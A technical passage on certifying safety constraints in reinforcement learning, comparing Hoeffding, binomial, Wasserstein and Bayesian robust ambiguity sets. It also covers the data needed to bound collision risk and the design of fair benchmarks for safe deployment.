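Knowing in advance how the value function orders the states allows a smaller ambiguity set. With 50 states, 5 actions and 100 observed transitions per state-action pair, the set's radius falls from 0.93 to 0.50. Reaching a radius of 0.2 takes about 620 transitions per pair instead of 2,160. If the value functions for reward and cost order the states differently, each needs its own ambiguity set.

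A longer horizon multiplies every one-step margin. Suppose a robot has the same probability of slipping at every step, and a slip causes a collision that costs 1 and ends the run. To keep the discounted cost within 0.05, the slip probability must be at most 0.0058 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.00053 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The table shows how many collision-free logged transitions each method needs to certify each limit with $\delta = 0.05$.

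| Method | Single step | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | 59 | 511 | 5,600 |
| Moment rule, uniform prior | 105 | 914 | 10,100 |
| Hoeffding bound | 600 | 43,800 | 5.3 million |
| Wasserstein ball, Kandel and Moura's radius | 2,400 | 175,000 | 21 million |

Raising $\gamma$ from $0.9$ to $0.99$ makes the horizon ten times longer, so the exact bound needs 11 times as much data and Hoeffding's bound 121 times as much. If the log contains no collisions, the exact bound shrinks as $1/n$, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ because it is based on the variance of a fair coin toss even when the event is rare. The margin in Wang and Zhou's nested risk measure depends on the variance of the next state's value, so it is also smaller when that variance is small. Once the log contains collisions, all these margins shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, though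 their sizes still differ.

### When the set has 95% coverage and the policy has more

If an ambiguity set has 95% coverage, the policy can still meet its budget in many of the 5% of cases where the set misses the true model. The gap between the set's coverage and the probability that the policy meets its budget grows with the number of states, because a rectangular set allows the worst case to occur in every state at once.

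Suppose a policy passes through 25 states, and uncertainty about each one adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the total cost. With two actions per state, a 95% set that covers all 50 state-action pairs needs a margin of $3.09\,\sigma$ for each. The worst case adds 25 of these margins, for a total of $77\,\sigma$. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only $5\,\sigma$. The bound is therefore 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability that this policy's cost exceeds it is practically zero.

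A 95% bound for this one policy requires a total margin of $8.2\,\sigma$, or $0.33\,\sigma$ per state. The probability that the errors in all 25 states stay within their margins is about one in 100,000. An uncertainty set can therefore be large enough to ensure the policy meets the constraint with 95% probability, even though the set almost certainly excludes the true model.

Some of the excess is needed to protect all policies at once, but separate normal bounds for all $2^{25}$ deterministic policies would need only 5.9 standard deviations, far fewer than 15. The rectangular set is less wasteful if the errors rise and fall together because they share a cause, such as the friction of one floor. The total then has a standard deviation of $25\,\sigma$, so the bound is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean.

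The stated confidence level can also have little effect on the result. With 50 states, 5 actions and 100 transitions per pair, the Hoeffding radius is 0.93 at 95% confidence and still 0.90 at 10%. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) uses this formula with $\delta = 0.9$ and calls $\delta$ the confidence level. In the formula, however, $\delta$ is the failure probability, so the paper's sets have a nominal confidence of only 10%. Correcting this would barely change the radius in a problem of this size, because the number of states dominates the logarithm.

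### Robust optimisation around a posterior

A posterior accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but assumes the likelihood is correct. An ambiguity set can allow for errors in the likelihood, but it doesn't weight its members by how plausible they are. Several methods combine the two, and what they protect against depends on which uncertainties they average over and which they take the worst case over.

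Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, draw parameters $\theta$ from the posterior, put a KL ball around the distribution $P_\theta$ for each, and average the worst-case costs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{post}}\Big[\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_\theta)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}]\Big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{post}}\big[\mu_\theta + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\sigma_\theta\big].$$

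Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost under $P_\theta$, and the approximation holds for small $\epsilon$. The balls guard against a wrong likelihood. The method adds no separate margin for uncertainty about $\theta$, because it averages over $\theta$. With $\epsilon = 0$, the method reduces to the posterior-mean rule, which deployed the unsafe corridor in 42% of logs.

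If the costs in the earlier made-up posterior are collision probabilities, 90% of the models give a probability of 0 and 10% give 0.4. A radius of 0.01 raises 0.4 to 0.47 and leaves 0 unchanged, so the average is 0.047 and the policy still meets a budget of 0.05. Shapiro and colleagues also describe a variant that puts the KL ball around the posterior itself. With the same radius, an adversary can then raise the weight of the dangerous models from 10% to 14.5%, so the average is 0.058 and the policy fails. This variant guards against poorly chosen prior weights, but it doesn't cover models that the posterior excludes.

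Their inequality supports a radius equal to the full KL divergence between the true distribution and $P_\theta$, not the half that they argue is enough for an upper bound on the true cost. They treat the KL divergence as roughly equal to the chi-squared divergence (the average squared relative error of the probabilities), but it is only about half as large for similar distributions. If $P_\theta$ has a collision probability of 0.05 and the true value is 0.06, the full radius gives a worst case of 0.06 and half the radius gives 0.057.

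Shapiro and colleagues tested the method on a newsvendor problem with 20 observed demands and 200 simulated datasets. They used an exponential model, although the true demand followed a truncated normal distribution. Planning with the posterior average had a mean cost of 32.2, and using the estimated full radius raised it to 38.6. A smaller radius, just large enough for the ball to contain a distribution with the same estimated best decision, raised the mean cost only to 33.2 and cut the variance of the cost by 28%. When the exponential model was correct, the smaller radius cut the variance by 17% and left the mean cost almost unchanged. A Wasserstein ball based on squared distances did better than the Bayesian method when the model was wrong and worse when it was correct.

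The average of several worst cases does not correspond to any single worst distribution. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, therefore use the posterior to build a single set of distributions and optimise against its worst member. They define this set in two ways. The first is a KL ball around the posterior predictive distribution, which mixes all the models according to their posterior weights. The second contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the models, averaged over the posterior, is at most $\epsilon$. For common families such as the normal and the binomial, the second set is a KL ball around one member of the family, with radius $\epsilon - G$, where $G$ grows with the spread of the posterior.

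Oddly, if a user keeps $\epsilon$ fixed, a more uncertain posterior gives a smaller ball, because its $G$ is larger. In the corridor with 2 collisions and a uniform prior, the ball is centred on a collision probability of 0.025, below the posterior mean of 0.029, and is empty unless $\epsilon$ is at least 0.0048. The worst case bounds the true cost if $\epsilon$ is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. The required $\epsilon$ depends on that unknown distribution, and Dellaporta and colleagues suggest estimating it from the data, without attaching a confidence level to the estimate.

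Gupta's near-optimal Bayesian sets (2019) address the gap between set-level and policy-level coverage. Dellaporta and colleagues describe the method as a search for the smallest convex set with a posterior feasibility guarantee, meaning that any decision that meets its constraint for every member of the set also meets it with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. All members belong to the assumed model family, so the set covers uncertainty about the parameters but does not protect against a wrong likelihood. Petrik and Russell note that a 2015 version of Gupta's work also builds sets that are not confidence regions, but that its setting and objectives differ markedly from theirs and do not readily apply to robust MDPs.

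### Hybrids for sequential problems

The tests by Shapiro and colleagues and by Dellaporta and colleagues used newsvendor and portfolio problems, which have one decision stage and no safety budget. Sequential methods usually combine Bayesian and robust treatments more simply, by taking the worst case over models that are plausible under the posterior. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) adds a cost budget to this formulation. The policy must meet the budget under the worst plausible model but may maximise reward under the best one, as in LAMBDA. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) describes a method that re-plans as its credible sets shrink. The planned value is a lower bound on the true value if the sets contain the true model.

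Russel and colleagues also include a cost budget. They centre their Hoeffding balls on the posterior mean and note that Bayesian sets could replace these balls. Their algorithm simulates runs from the model that is worst for the main objective and measures the constrained cost on the same runs, so it can underestimate the worst-case cost. In their inventory experiment, they compare return distributions but do not report how often a policy exceeded its budget.

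RAMU, the method of Queeney and Benosman, would be a constrained hybrid of the Bayesian and robust approaches if a posterior replaced its user-chosen distribution over models, though it would still treat the model as if it were redrawn at every step. *Episodic Bayesian Optimal Control with Unknown Randomness Distributions* (2023) plans with the posterior average in each episode instead of a worst case. Its values converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes if the model family is correct, but this guarantee offers little protection in the early episodes.

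A direct way to add a robust margin to a chance constraint is to draw models from the posterior, compute the policy's worst-case cost in a small ball around each, and require at least a share $1-\delta$ of these costs to stay within budget. For a fixed policy and rectangular balls, this takes one robust evaluation per draw. In the corridor example with a uniform prior, a radius of 0.01 lets the operator deploy only after a log without collisions, which lowers the chance of deploying in the safe corridor from 74% to 37%. When crowded days cause collisions to cluster, as in the earlier ten-day log, the chance of deploying at an average collision probability of 0.051 falls only from 18% to 12%. This error rate stays above 5% because the margin does not correct the likelihood, which counts clustered crossings as independent evidence.

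### What a fair benchmark would report

Comparing methods at their nominal settings can mislead, because a 95% credible bound, a 95% Hoeffding ball and a hand-picked radius correspond to very different levels of caution. A fair benchmark would vary $\delta$ or the radius for each method and plot reward against the measured rate of unsafe deployments, so that readers could compare rewards at the same rate. In the corridor, all the rules would lie on one curve. Shapiro and colleagues and Dellaporta and colleagues do vary the radius, but they plot the mean cost against its variance, which does not show how often a bound failed.

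The benchmark should fix the true models in advance and include some that are just over budget. Drawing them all from the prior would favour Bayesian methods, and placing them all inside the ambiguity set would favour robust ones. The benchmark should also include a misleading prior, clustered data, data logged under a different policy and a change in the dynamics after training. Each method's radius or prior should be set from information an operator would have, without access to the test models.

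For each true model, the results should include how often the method deploys a policy that exceeds the cost budget, by how much, and how often it finds no acceptable policy. When it finds none, the fallback's reward should count toward the average. Otherwise, a method that seldom deploys can report a high average from its easiest cases. The gap between the certified cost and the true cost is also useful for distinguishing a cautious bound from a poor policy.

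The ranking also depends on the computing budget. In the newsvendor tests of Dellaporta and colleagues, their sets did better than the method of Shapiro and colleagues when each was limited to 25 or 100 samples. With 900 samples, most of that advantage disappeared in two of the three settings. In the portfolio problem with 28 stocks, their faster version achieved a similar mean and variance to the older method, but solved each case in about 0.01 seconds instead of several seconds.

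Finally, measuring an error rate takes many repetitions. If 10 of 200 simulated logs lead to an unsafe policy, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 2.4% to 9.0%. Deep reinforcement learning experiments often use five random seeds, and five seeds without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%.
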